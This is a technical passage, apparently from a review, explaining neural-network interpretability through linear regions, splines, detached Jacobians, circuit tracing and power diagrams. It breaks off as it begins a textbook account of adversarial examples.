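A ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b is the case R = 2. Setting a₁ = 0, b₁ = 0, a₂ = w and b₂ = b gives

s(x) = max(0, w · x + b).

Other common operations have the same form. The absolute value is max(−z, z), and max-pooling over four values is a maximum of four affine functions. A layer has one max-affine spline for each output, and Balestriero and Baraniuk call this list of splines a max-affine spline operator. A network applies several of these operators in a row.

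A maximum of affine functions is always convex, so between two inputs it never rises above the straight line that joins its values there. A network of several layers can be non-convex. In the running example, h1 and h2 are both convex, but f is 3.5 at both (1, 2) and (3, 2) and 4.5 halfway between them. This happens because the output weight on h2 is −2. If no weight after the first layer were negative, the network would be convex, and a single max-affine spline could represent it.

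Max-affine splines are also closely related to clustering. The r with the largest a_r · x + b_r is also the r with the smallest

‖x − a_r‖² − ‖a_r‖² − 2b_r,

because this expression equals ‖x‖² − 2(a_r · x + b_r), and ‖x‖² is the same for every r. Each spline therefore sorts inputs into cells around the centers a_r. This resembles k-means clustering, which assigns every point to the nearest of k centers, and the two are identical when b_r = −‖a_r‖²/2.

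Balestriero and Baraniuk used the regions to compare images. For a ReLU layer, they defined the distance between two images as the share of neurons that are on for one and off for the other. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, an image's nearest neighbors in the first layer had similar colors and shapes. In later layers, its nearest neighbors were mostly images of the same class.

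The researchers repeated the test with a network trained on shuffled labels and with an untrained one. The neighbors in the early layers looked much the same in all three networks. Similar-looking images can therefore have similar activation patterns even in an untrained network.

### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues record which neurons are on in a sequence of hidden layers, and use this pattern to identify a region in the space of activations that enter the first of those layers. For one late layer of InceptionV1, this space has 40,768 dimensions. The pattern also describes a path through the network, because it lists the neurons that pass a signal on.

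A network has too many regions to study one by one. The researchers argue that nearby regions have similar local linear maps, so a group of them can serve as a feature. Two neighboring regions usually differ in the state of one neuron, and their maps differ only by that neuron's contribution. In the running example, crossing from the top wedge to the right wedge changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (−1, 3). The difference, (−2, 2), is h2's input weights, (1, −1), multiplied by its output weight, −2.

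This change is large because the example has only two neurons. In a network with thousands, one neuron should usually matter little unless its weights are unusually large. Black and colleagues therefore expect the difference between two maps to grow, on average, with the Hamming distance between their patterns (the number of neurons whose states differ). This may hold less well in deep networks, where neighboring gradients are less alike.

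From this argument they derive three predictions:

- A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning.
- Boundaries are denser between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with the same meaning.
- A direction keeps its meaning until the activation vector crosses an area with many boundaries.

### Clusters with one meaning

To test the first prediction, Black and colleagues collected activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small and grouped them with HDBSCAN, a program that finds dense clusters of points. They looked at the images or words in each cluster and found that most clusters had one recognizable meaning. Some in InceptionV1 corresponded to a specific type of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT-2 corresponded to DNA strings or particular emotional states.

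They also clustered the activation patterns, using only the on/off states. One cluster in an early layer of GPT-2 grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer grouped different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Patterns taken from several late layers formed clusters for decimal points, spans of time, and references to figures and tables. The researchers named the clusters by reading the examples and were sometimes unsure, as with the label "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

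The patterns work well despite discarding the size of every activation, because each on/off state is also an inequality, and thousands of these together confine the activations to a small region.

The clusters show that nearby activations tend to have similar meanings, but they are weaker evidence that a polysemantic direction splits into single-meaning regions. In the online discussion of the work, a reader suggested testing this more directly by projecting activations onto one such direction and checking whether each meaning forms its own cluster along it. An untrained network, like those of Balestriero and Baraniuk, could also be a useful control, because some clusters may reflect similarities already present in the inputs.

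Black and colleagues also checked whether each direction had a single meaning. They extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of activations as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries. They then measured how closely each activation aligned with each direction and compared the results with the clusters of activation patterns.

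Even these directions largely had a single meaning, as did directions found in the same way in InceptionV1. If meaning depended mainly on the region, the directions should have changed meaning across region boundaries. The researchers concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer.

### Boundaries between classes

The evidence for the second prediction was clearer. Black and colleagues recorded InceptionV1's activations for pairs of images. For each pair, they divided the Hamming distance between the two patterns by the straight-line distance between the activations. Otherwise, images of different classes would seem to have more boundaries between them simply because their activations are farther apart. In the running example, the patterns of (1, 2) and (3, 2) differ in one neuron and the points are 2 apart, so the boundary density is 0.5.

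In the trained network, the average density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). An untrained network did not show lower density within classes, so training must have produced the effect.

The difference was greater in layers closer to the output. The researchers had expected this because early layers detect lines and curves, which can differ greatly between two pictures of dogs, while later layers detect features that dogs share, such as fur and faces.

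This measure misses a neuron that switches on and then off again between the two activations. A second test avoids the problem by estimating the density around points along a path from one image's activations to another's. The density was highest in the middle, where the network's answer passed through several other classes, but the researchers describe this trend as relatively weak.

### How far a direction keeps its meaning

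The third prediction was that the class would change where boundaries were dense. To test this, Black and colleagues scaled a hidden layer's activations up and down and tracked the boundary density and the class scores.

The density did peak, about halfway between the original activations and zero. The peak appeared in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in an untrained network. As they scaled the activations up, the vector crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the class still changed in many places. They concluded that boundaries mark only the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

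In the running example, the class can change even when the input stays within one region. The inputs (1, 0.25) and (4, 1) point in the same direction, and both neurons stay on between them. But f is 0.25 at the first input and −0.5 at the second, so the label changes. Scaling up the input makes the weighted sum −x1 + 3x2 more negative until it outweighs the constant 0.5.

### Objections and replies

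GPT-2 uses GELU, so it has no true regions, and its on/off patterns depend on an arbitrary threshold at zero. The slope of GELU is about 0.42 at z = −0.1, 0.58 at z = 0.1 and 1.01 at z = 3. The threshold separates the first two inputs and groups the last two, although the slopes at the first two are much closer. Black and colleagues reply that their arguments also apply to GELU, with blurred boundaries instead of sharp ones, and point to an extension of spline theory to smooth activations. They leave open how to treat attention, which multiplies activations from different positions in the text.

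Normalization raises another difficulty, because transformers rescale the activation vector before passing it to each layer. A reader argued that rescaling leaves a direction unchanged but may move the vector into a different region, so training should favor meaningful directions over meaningful regions. The researchers agreed that this seemed reasonable, but added that regions and directions can coincide. If every boundary passes through the origin, as in the four wedges of the running example, rescaling never moves a vector out of its region. Each layer is still nonlinear, however, and they said that regions become relevant only for what a purely linear account leaves out.

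The same reader replied with a more general objection. Every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even a randomly initialized one, so the mathematics alone cannot show that regions help anyone understand a network. The case for directions requires only that they have a meaning before and after each nonlinear step, not that the network be linear. The researcher's job is then to explain how the step turns the first set of directions into the second.

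Black and colleagues are cautious about how much regions help. They describe regions as an addition to directions, and on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, they write "we're not sure". Their results on boundary density show that training arranges boundaries in a way related to meaning, but no experiment in the paper shows that regions explain a network's behavior better than directions do.

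The most serious limitation, which the researchers raise themselves, is that regions do not yet yield features that can be understood separately. Clustering assigns each activation to one group, but a photograph may show several features at once, such as a duck, water and sunshine. To represent every combination of 20 features that can each be present or absent, a researcher could need about a million clusters, but only 20 directions.

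They reply that if each combination of features switches on different neurons, each combination does act like a separate feature. These combinations probably follow regularities that researchers could learn to describe. One suggestion is to look for directions instead of clusters in the space of activation patterns. In the online discussion, though, they said they expected such directions to interact, so simply adding them together would probably not always work.

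### How regions move during training

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) studied how the boundaries between regions reach their positions. They were interested in grokking, in which a network becomes accurate on new data long after it has fitted its training data almost perfectly. They found a related effect, which they call delayed robustness. A ResNet18 classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs began to resist adversarial examples only after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on them as on ordinary test images.

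To follow the boundaries, the researchers measured the "local complexity" around an input x:

1. They choose P random perpendicular directions and move a small distance r from x both ways along each, which gives 2P points. Usually P is 25 and r is 0.005.
2. They count the neurons in the first layer that are on for some of these points and off for others. A boundary of each of these neurons must pass between the points.
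3. They pass the points through the layer and repeat the count in the next one.

In the running example, four points at distance 0.2 from (1, 2) give a count of 0, while four points at the same distance from (1.9, 2) give a count of 1, because the boundary of h2 passes between the points in the second group. In deep networks the count is approximate, because each layer distorts the shape the points form. The researchers found little distortion in a convolutional network when r was 0.014 or less.

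Local complexity usually went through three phases. It first fell, although this depended on the network's initialization. It then rose around both training and test images until the network fitted the training data. Much later it fell again, and this second fall always began before the delayed gain in accuracy or robustness.

In a network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, the late fall also occurred around random points, so it was unclear where the boundaries had gone. Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to draw the exact regions on a slice through three training digits. The boundaries had gathered near the border between classes, leaving larger regions around the digits. They call this region migration. This result agrees with Black and colleagues' finding that boundaries are denser between classes, and it comes from a ReLU network, which has true regions.

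A region also determines which neurons take part in a computation. Humayun and colleagues therefore interpret local complexity as the density of different circuits (sets of connected neurons that perform a computation). On this view, a network late in training uses fewer circuits near its data. This is clearest in the deeper layers, which have large areas where all inputs within an area use the same circuit.

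They then varied the training and recorded when robustness appeared:

| Change | Network and data | Robustness appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | Fully connected, digits | Earlier |
| Width from 20 to 2,000 neurons | Fully connected, digits | Earlier |
| Training images from 1,000 to 60,000 | Fully connected, digits | Earlier |
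| The same increase, with random labels | Fully connected, digits | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | Fully connected, digits | Later |
| Batch normalization added | ResNet18 and a convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Much later or never |

The last row limits how widely the result applies, because many image networks use batch normalization. Humayun and colleagues show that batch normalization places boundaries as close to the training data as possible. When they trained a ResNet18 with it on the full ImageNet, local complexity kept rising. Black and colleagues' version of InceptionV1 also used batch normalization, so region migration may not explain their result.

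Networks with GELU behaved much like those with ReLU. The researchers saw similar phases in a transformer that learned modular addition and in a 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare. In these networks, the method counts sign changes instead of true boundaries.

The order of events suggests that region migration contributes to robustness but does not prove it. The researchers also could not explain why the migration comes so late. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Under certain assumptions, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits local complexity late in training, and networks with more weight decay typically had lower complexity. But weight decay cannot explain the late migration in most of Humayun and colleagues' experiments, which did not use it.

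### Sparse autoencoders as splines

Sparse autoencoders are one of the main tools for finding directions in language models. They are small networks that rewrite an activation vector x as a list z, the code, and then try to reconstruct x from it:

z = ρ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The code can have many more entries than x, but training or the choice of ρ keeps most of them at zero. Ideally each entry stands for one concept, and the matching column of W_dec is that concept's direction.

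*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami et al., 2025) points out that these autoencoders have regions of their own. If ρ is ReLU, the autoencoder computes one affine map wherever the same entries of z are active. The same holds for TopK, which keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. These regions do not have to match any boundaries in the language model.

For TopK, the clustering formula given earlier also describes the regions. Let μ_i be row i of W_enc and b_i its bias. The K largest entries are those with the K smallest values of

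‖x − μ_i‖² − α_i, where α_i = ‖μ_i‖² + 2b_i.

Each region therefore consists of the points that share the same K nearest centers, with distances adjusted by the weights α_i. Together the regions form a power diagram of order K. With ten entries and K = 2, there are at most 45 regions. Budd and colleagues prove that every such diagram corresponds to some TopK autoencoder, so a designer could in principle choose the regions first and then work out the encoder.

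Budd and colleagues also compare sparse autoencoders with two other ways to compress data. K-means replaces each point with the center of its cluster. Local principal component analysis is more accurate because it also records how the point differs from the center along the few directions in which the cluster varies most. They prove that the best possible piecewise affine autoencoder takes the form of local principal component analysis. On 100 points in three clusters, a sparse autoencoder consistently had lower error than k-means and higher error than local principal component analysis.

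The local method is harder to interpret because the first entry of its code can have unrelated meanings in different clusters. A sparse autoencoder uses the same directions in every region and changes only which of them are active. It gives up some accuracy so that each entry can keep its meaning everywhere, a property that the clusters of Black and colleagues lack.

The spline view also led to a new training method. The encoder alone determines the regions, and once it is fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best decoder exactly. Budd and colleagues therefore alternate between improving the encoder by gradient descent and solving for the decoder.

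With ReLU, the method reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B better than standard training did, especially when data were scarce, and its codes were about 15% sparser. With TopK, it did worse than standard training, and its test error grew rapidly for small K.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee that a code describes how the model works. Budd and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which sparse autoencoders found features in transformers with random weights. Automated interpretability ratings for these features were very similar to those for a trained model. Units can look meaningful because of patterns in the data rather than anything the network has learned, as in Balestriero and Baraniuk's untrained image networks.

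### Regions and directions in 2026

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) revives the argument for activation patterns. It argues that a network must give two groups of inputs different patterns for them to influence the output in consistently different ways. Researchers often look for a direction that separates the two groups' activations, but later layers may treat both groups alike. In the left wedge of the running example, x1 separates (−1, 0) from (−3, 0), but f is 0.5 at both.

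This argument applies to how the network responds to changes, not to every difference in output. For example, f(1, 2) = 3.5 and f(1, 3) = 4.5, even though both inputs have the same pattern. The paper suggests that ignoring later layers may explain why sparse autoencoders and linear classifiers of activations are often unreliable in practical tasks.

Most of the field has not adopted activation patterns as its units of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes a shift from neurons to directions and low-dimensional curved surfaces. Under the review's standard, a feature should also pass a causal test, in which strengthening or suppressing it changes the behavior associated with the concept. Black and colleagues' clusters and density measurements do not meet this standard, because they come only from observing the network.

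Shafran, Ronen and colleagues do test their units by intervening in *From Directions to Regions* (2026). They model the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as overlapping Gaussian clusters, each with a center and a few directions of variation. This is close to the local method that Budd and colleagues found to be more accurate than a sparse autoencoder. Steering the models' behavior with these clusters often worked better than steering with sparse autoencoders. The clusters are based on where activations are concentrated, not where neurons switch, so the result supports describing activations locally but does not show that activation patterns are the right way to do it.

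## Reading language models as locally linear

A transformer with smooth activations, attention and normalization is not exactly linear on any region of its inputs. Researchers can still describe one with linear maps if they hold parts of the model fixed, replace parts of it, or take a limit. Each step narrows the inputs for which the description is exact, sometimes to a single text.

### Freezing the nonlinear factors

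Most nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply or divide a linear quantity by a factor that depends on the input, such as SiLU's gate, attention's softmax weights or RMSNorm's denominator. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computes these factors for one text and then treats them as constants, so that only linear steps remain:

1. The program runs the model on the text, in which each token i has an embedding vector x_i.
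2. It marks the gates, softmax weights and normalization denominators as constants, so that the software ignores them when it takes derivatives.
3. It computes the Jacobian of the model's output vector y with respect to each embedding. This gives one matrix J_i per token, and Golden calls the whole set the detached Jacobian.
4. It checks that y = J_1 x_1 + J_2 x_2 + … + J_k x_k.

The final layer converts the vector y into scores for the next token. The sum needs no offset because the linear layers in these models have no biases. Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In double precision, the error was less than 10⁻¹³ of the length of y. The method needs no training, and it took about 10 seconds for an eight-token text on a model with three billion parameters.

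The ordinary Jacobian, which includes the derivatives of the gates and denominators, did not come close to reproducing y. RMSNorm shows why. Doubling its input leaves its output unchanged, so its rate of change in that direction, which is its ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input, is zero. Freezing the denominator gives the correct output, but the frozen map wrongly predicts that doubling the input doubles the output.

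SiLU shows the same conflict on a smaller scale. At z = 1 the gate is 0.731, so the frozen map is 0.731z.

| z | SiLU(z) | Frozen at z = 1 | Tangent at z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.73 | −1.12 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.19 | 2.59 |

The frozen map is the straight line from the origin through the point on the curve at z = 1. Its slope is 0.73, but the curve's slope at that point is 0.93, so the tangent is more accurate for small steps away from z = 1. The tangent's error shrinks with the square of the step, while the frozen map's error shrinks only in proportion to the step.

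A ReLU neuron without a bias has no such conflict, because its frozen factor and its slope are either both 1 or both 0. Without its constant 0.5, the running example computes f = h1 − 2h2. Freezing the two neurons at (1, 2) gives x1 + x2, which is both the tangent there and the exact formula throughout the top wedge.

For a language model, the detached Jacobian is exact only for the text that produced it. The final version of the paper calls the models pointwise linear and states that they are not piecewise linear, although the title of an earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), suggests a broader claim. Golden argues that the surrounding neighborhood matters less for language models, since real inputs are always tokens and most nearby vectors don't correspond to any word. But people who want an explanation often ask what would happen if one word were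 different, and the detached Jacobian can't reliably predict that because replacing a word changes its embedding by a large step.

### Why the frozen map is not unique

Golden found that one or a few directions dominate each matrix of the detached Jacobian. He measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions. A matrix with singular values 10, 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 105/100 = 1.05. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

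The main directions often correspond to recognizable words. For example, Qwen 3 14B predicted "only" after "The bridge out of Marin is the". From about layer 25, the top singular vectors matched words such as "bridge", "highway", "exit" and "only", but in earlier layers they were unintelligible.

These findings are weaker evidence than the tiny reconstruction error suggests, because many matrices reproduce the output equally well. For one token in Llama 3.2 3B, the equation y = Jx sets 3,072 conditions on a matrix with about 9.4 million entries. One solution is

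J = y xᵀ / ‖x‖²,

which exists for any nonzero input and any output. It has rank 1, and its only output direction is the prediction itself. A low rank and words that resemble the prediction would therefore appear even in a matrix that contained no information about the model's inner workings. The detached Jacobian does contain such information, since the program builds it from the model's own weights and gates, but it also depends on which factors the researcher freezes.

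Gated units illustrate this choice. Suppose the gate's pre-activation is 1 and the other branch is 2. The SiLU of 1 is 0.731, so the unit returns 0.731 × 2 = 1.46. The earlier version of Golden's work freezes the whole SiLU factor, which gives 0.731 times the other branch. Freezing the other branch and the sigmoid instead gives 1.46 times the gate's pre-activation. Both maps return 1.46 here, as does any weighted average of them. If the gate's pre-activation rises to 1.5, the true output is 2.45, but the first map still gives 1.46 and the second gives 2.19. Because the first map holds the SiLU factor constant, it assigns no credit to whatever opened the gate.

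Intervening on a model's activations can test whether a map captures more than the model's output. Golden computed the matrices at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of a new text, and mixed the result into that text's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden presents three such examples as pilot results. They show that the matrices encode the concept, but the matrices may act much like an ordinary steering vector, because a matrix close to rank 1 sends almost every input in nearly the same direction.

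### Replacing the feed-forward layers

Circuit tracing also freezes attention and normalization, but it replaces the feed-forward layers with a network that is easier to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder has millions of units called features, only a small number of which are active at a time. Each feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its activation function, JumpReLU, returns the pre-activation if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise.

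A model that uses the transcoder in place of its feed-forward layers does not behave exactly like the original. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder kept the most likely next token the same on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

A "local replacement model", built to study a single prompt, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. It replaces the feed-forward layers with transcoders and, at every layer and token position, adds the difference between the original feed-forward output and the transcoder's as a constant. It also fixes the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values from the original model on that prompt.

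The thresholds are now its only nonlinear steps. A feature's pre-activation is a sum with one term for each earlier active feature, each token embedding and each error constant. The term from feature s to feature t is

a_s × w_st,

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st adds up all the paths between them through residual connections and frozen attention. As long as the same features stay on, the local replacement model is exactly affine in the embeddings. The inputs for which this holds form a convex polytope, as in a ReLU network, although the output of JumpReLU jumps at the boundary.

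The linearity also restricts what a feature can detect in one step. Suppose the model adds two digits and a feature should be on exactly when the sum is 5. Its pre-activation is a contribution from the first digit plus one from the second, so the pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must too. The model therefore needs intermediate features, which Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model computes 36 + 59, some features respond to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, and promote answers ending in 5. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

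Such experiments are necessary because the local replacement model matches the original's output but not necessarily its response to changes. Suppose a feed-forward layer outputs 2.0 in some direction and the transcoder outputs 1.7, so the error constant is 0.3. If a change in the input raises the layer's output to 2.6 and the transcoder's to 2.1, the replacement model computes 2.1 + 0.3 = 2.4 instead of 2.6.

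Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and the replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect this is partly because the replacement doesn't recompute the normalization denominators. They still found the method useful for ranking. The influence of one feature on another in the replacement had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original.

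The error constants also limit how much of a computation the method can explain. They act as inputs to later features, but the replacement model doesn't explain their values. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the one for Haiku had 21.7%. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, and the rest began at error constants. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the tokens. The method can explain even less on an unusual prompt. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with irregular capitals and scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on those tokens were errors, so they could not trace why the model refused.

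Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attends to particular words. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the method shows that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting step. Similarly, when Haiku chose the option "1945" for the end of World War II, the method showed information moving from the correct option but not how the model identified it as correct.

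Anthropic has released open-source tools for circuit tracing and used them on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations.

### Dividing hidden space into cells

The last step of a language model is linear whatever activation functions come before it. If h is the final hidden vector, after any normalization, the last layer gives token j the score W_j · h + b_j, and the model's top prediction is the token with the highest score. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, point out that this is also the token with the smallest value of

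‖h − W_j/2‖² − (b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4).

This expression equals ‖h‖² minus the score. It is the same clustering formula as for max-affine splines, up to a factor of two. The final layer therefore divides hidden space into a power diagram, also called a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, with one polytope for each token that can have the highest score.

These cells are exact for every possible h, but some tokens may not have one. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0) and no biases. The second token has the highest score when the first coordinate of h is positive, and the third does when it is negative. All three tie when it is zero, so no h gives the first token a higher score than both of the others.

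Ma and Wolfinger define each cell as a concept and a union of cells as a category, so "pet" includes the cells of "dog" and "cat". This definition is precise but narrow. The cell of "dog" contains the states in which the model's next word would be "dog", and a model can represent dogs without being about to mention them.

They also use the cells to look for hierarchies, such as "animal" above "dog". Without biases, their score for token j above token k is half of W_k · (W_j − W_k), which is positive when token k's vector W_k has a larger dot product with W_j than with itself. They interpret a positive score as one cell containing the other, which cannot be literally true because the cells don't overlap. The score still recovered known hierarchies better than an earlier method in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, its accuracy was 45%, below the 54% for random concepts.

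The case for linear pieces inside the model is weaker. If the input is a single token, attention can attend only to that token and becomes a linear map. The whole model is then piecewise linear if its activations are piecewise linear and the formula has no normalization. For smooth activations, Ma and Wolfinger replace each activation function with a small ReLU network. They prove that, for any given dataset, some set of replacements keeps the output within a chosen error on that data. However, the regions come from the replacement, and two ReLU networks that fit the same data equally well can have different regions. In gated models, the replacement must also approximate the product of the two branches, because changing only the activation to ReLU leaves a quadratic function.

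When there are several tokens, the researchers separate what a token's vector would become on its own from the shifts that other tokens cause through attention. This leads to the Geometric Lens, a method for interpreting hidden vectors. It runs a vector from some layer through the model's remaining layers, with attention restricted to the vector's own position, and labels the vector with the top-ranked output token. The lens uses the original activation functions, so it doesn't depend on the ReLU replacements, but it also doesn't compute region boundaries.

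For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Geometric Lens showed that the language model Phi-2 favored "Paris" without a leading space around layers 20 to 25, then switched to the grammatically correct token with a space. Two older methods, Logit Lens and Patchscopes, didn't reveal this switch. Logit Lens applies the final layer directly to the hidden vector. Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a different prompt, already gave the final answer by layer 6.

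A larger test used misleading prompts. One prompt describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. The models usually named one of the two irrelevant cities. Ma and Wolfinger checked whether each lens gave the correct city at layer 20. The table shows average accuracy over three sets of prompts, whose correct answers are Paris, London and Berlin.

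| Model | Normal output | Logit Lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0% | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 9% | 2% | 26% |

The Geometric Lens was best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and city and tied with Patchscopes in the other. The choice of layer may have helped it, because the researchers picked layer 20 after seeing that the Geometric Lens tended to give correct facts around there. Layer 20 is also near the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but near the middle of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. The results show that middle layers often hold a correct answer that the model later discards. They don't establish that a vector's label is its meaning, and Ma and Wolfinger leave for future work experiments that change the model's behavior.

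### Letting attention pick one token

Hard attention, which gives all its weight to one token, also produces a power diagram. Softmax attention approaches this limit as the temperature dividing the scores falls toward zero. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, fix the keys k_1, …, k_N and vary the query q. The queries for which q · k_j is at least as large as every other score form a polytope. In its interior, the output is token j's value vector, so hard attention with fixed keys and values is piecewise constant.

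In self-attention, the keys also depend on the input. If the keys and queries both vary, the boundaries generally curve, as they do in attention with ReLU.

With several heads, a region is a set of queries for which every head picks the same token. Su and Liu count the regions in a model with L layers, H heads per layer and vectors of dimension d. The model has ReLU feed-forward layers, hard attention and no normalization, and only one token's vector varies while the keys from the context stay fixed. As the text length N grows, the largest possible number of regions grows in proportion to

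N^(L · min(H, d − 1)).

With 12 layers and 12 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, the exponent is 144, so doubling the length of a long text multiplies the maximum number of regions by about 2¹⁴⁴. This is the maximum over all possible weights, and a trained model may have far fewer regions, as trained ReLU networks do.

Real softmax attention shares some of this geometry. Its highest-scoring token is the same at every temperature, so the boundaries where the winner changes are exact for real models with fixed keys. What changes is the output inside each cell. If the winning score leads every other by at least δ, after the usual scaling, the output differs from the winner's value vector by at most

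D (N − 1) e^(−δ),

where D is the largest distance from that value vector to any other. For 1,000 tokens and a lead of 10, the bound is about 0.045D. For a lead of 5 it is 6.7D, which is useless because the difference can never exceed D. Guaranteeing an error below 1% of D requires a lead of about 11.5. The hard limit is therefore a good description of heads that focus strongly on one token, but the theorem says little about heads that spread their weight over many.

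*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) uses hard attention to compare transformers with piecewise-linear networks. In a maxout network, every neuron returns the largest of several affine functions, so ReLU networks are a special case. The paper constructs transformers that approximate maxout networks as closely as desired with a similar number of parameters, using attention to find the maximum and feed-forward layers to compute the affine functions. Its measure of expressive power, based on the number of linear regions, grows exponentially with depth. These results describe what transformers could do with suitable weights, and don't show that training finds such weights or that an existing model has linear regions.

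### Soft splines

Smooth activations can also be described as averages over linear pieces. Balestriero and Baraniuk, who had described ReLU layers as max-affine splines, extended the theory in this direction in a second work from 2018. A ReLU neuron chooses the larger of two pieces, 0 and z. A soft spline gives each piece a probability and averages them. With softmax probabilities and a sharpness parameter λ, the average is

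(0 · e⁰ + z · e^(λz)) / (e⁰ + e^(λz)) = z / (1 + e^(−λz)).

At λ = 1, this is SiLU. As λ increases, it approaches ReLU, and the largest gap between the two is about 0.28/λ. At λ = 0, both pieces have equal weight, so the function is the line z/2. GELU is an average of the same two pieces, with Φ(z) as the probability of the piece z.

The same formula describes the output of an attention head over two tokens with values 0 and z and scores 0 and λz. It also lets us read the factor that Golden freezes as the probability of the piece z. For SiLU at z = 1, this probability is 0.731, and the frozen map holds it constant.

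A soft spline is exact for every input, but it gives each piece a probability that changes continuously with z instead of assigning the input to one piece, so it doesn't restore regions. This supports the suggestion in Black and colleagues' work on the polytope lens that GELU networks have blurred boundaries, but it doesn't provide boundaries that a program could locate.

### Language models that use ReLU

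Some language models do not use smooth activations. Meta's OPT models (2022) use plain ReLU, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models (2024) use squared ReLU, max(0, z)².

With plain ReLU, each feed-forward layer again has exact regions and local linear maps in the space of its own inputs. A neuron that is off contributes exactly zero, so, unlike in GPT-2, its on/off state doesn't depend on an arbitrary threshold. If a researcher also freezes the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values for one text, the rest of the model is an ordinary ReLU network in the embeddings. Its local linear maps are exact throughout their regions and need no transcoder or error constant. However, they describe the frozen model, and in the original model changing the text would also change the attention weights and denominators.

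Squared ReLU restores less of the piecewise linear structure than ReLU does. A neuron still has an exact off state, and a feed-forward layer still divides its input space into polytopes, but the layer's function is quadratic on each of them. The activation's slope is continuous at z = 0, where its second derivative jumps from 0 to 2. Freezing is also less accurate than for SiLU. At z = 1 the frozen factor is max(0, 1) = 1, so at z = 1.5 the frozen map gives 1.5, while the tangent gives 2 and the true value is 2.25. Each such layer doubles the degree, so even with attention and normalization frozen, L layers can produce polynomials of degree 2^L, and the boundaries of later neurons are generally curved.

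## Searching for adversarial examples region by region

Within a region, an attacker can use the local linear map to find which small changes lower the correct label's score fastest. According to one well-known theory, adversarial examples exist because networks are so close to linear. But an attacker who wants the smallest possible change also has to know where each map stops applying.

### The linear explanation

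Suppose a model computes the score w · x, and an attacker may change each of its n inputs by at most ε. The attacker can change the score most by moving every input by ε, in a direction that depends on the sign of its weight. The total change is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Each term is small, but there is one for every input. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the score changes by 7.84. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only about 0.28, because most of the terms cancel.

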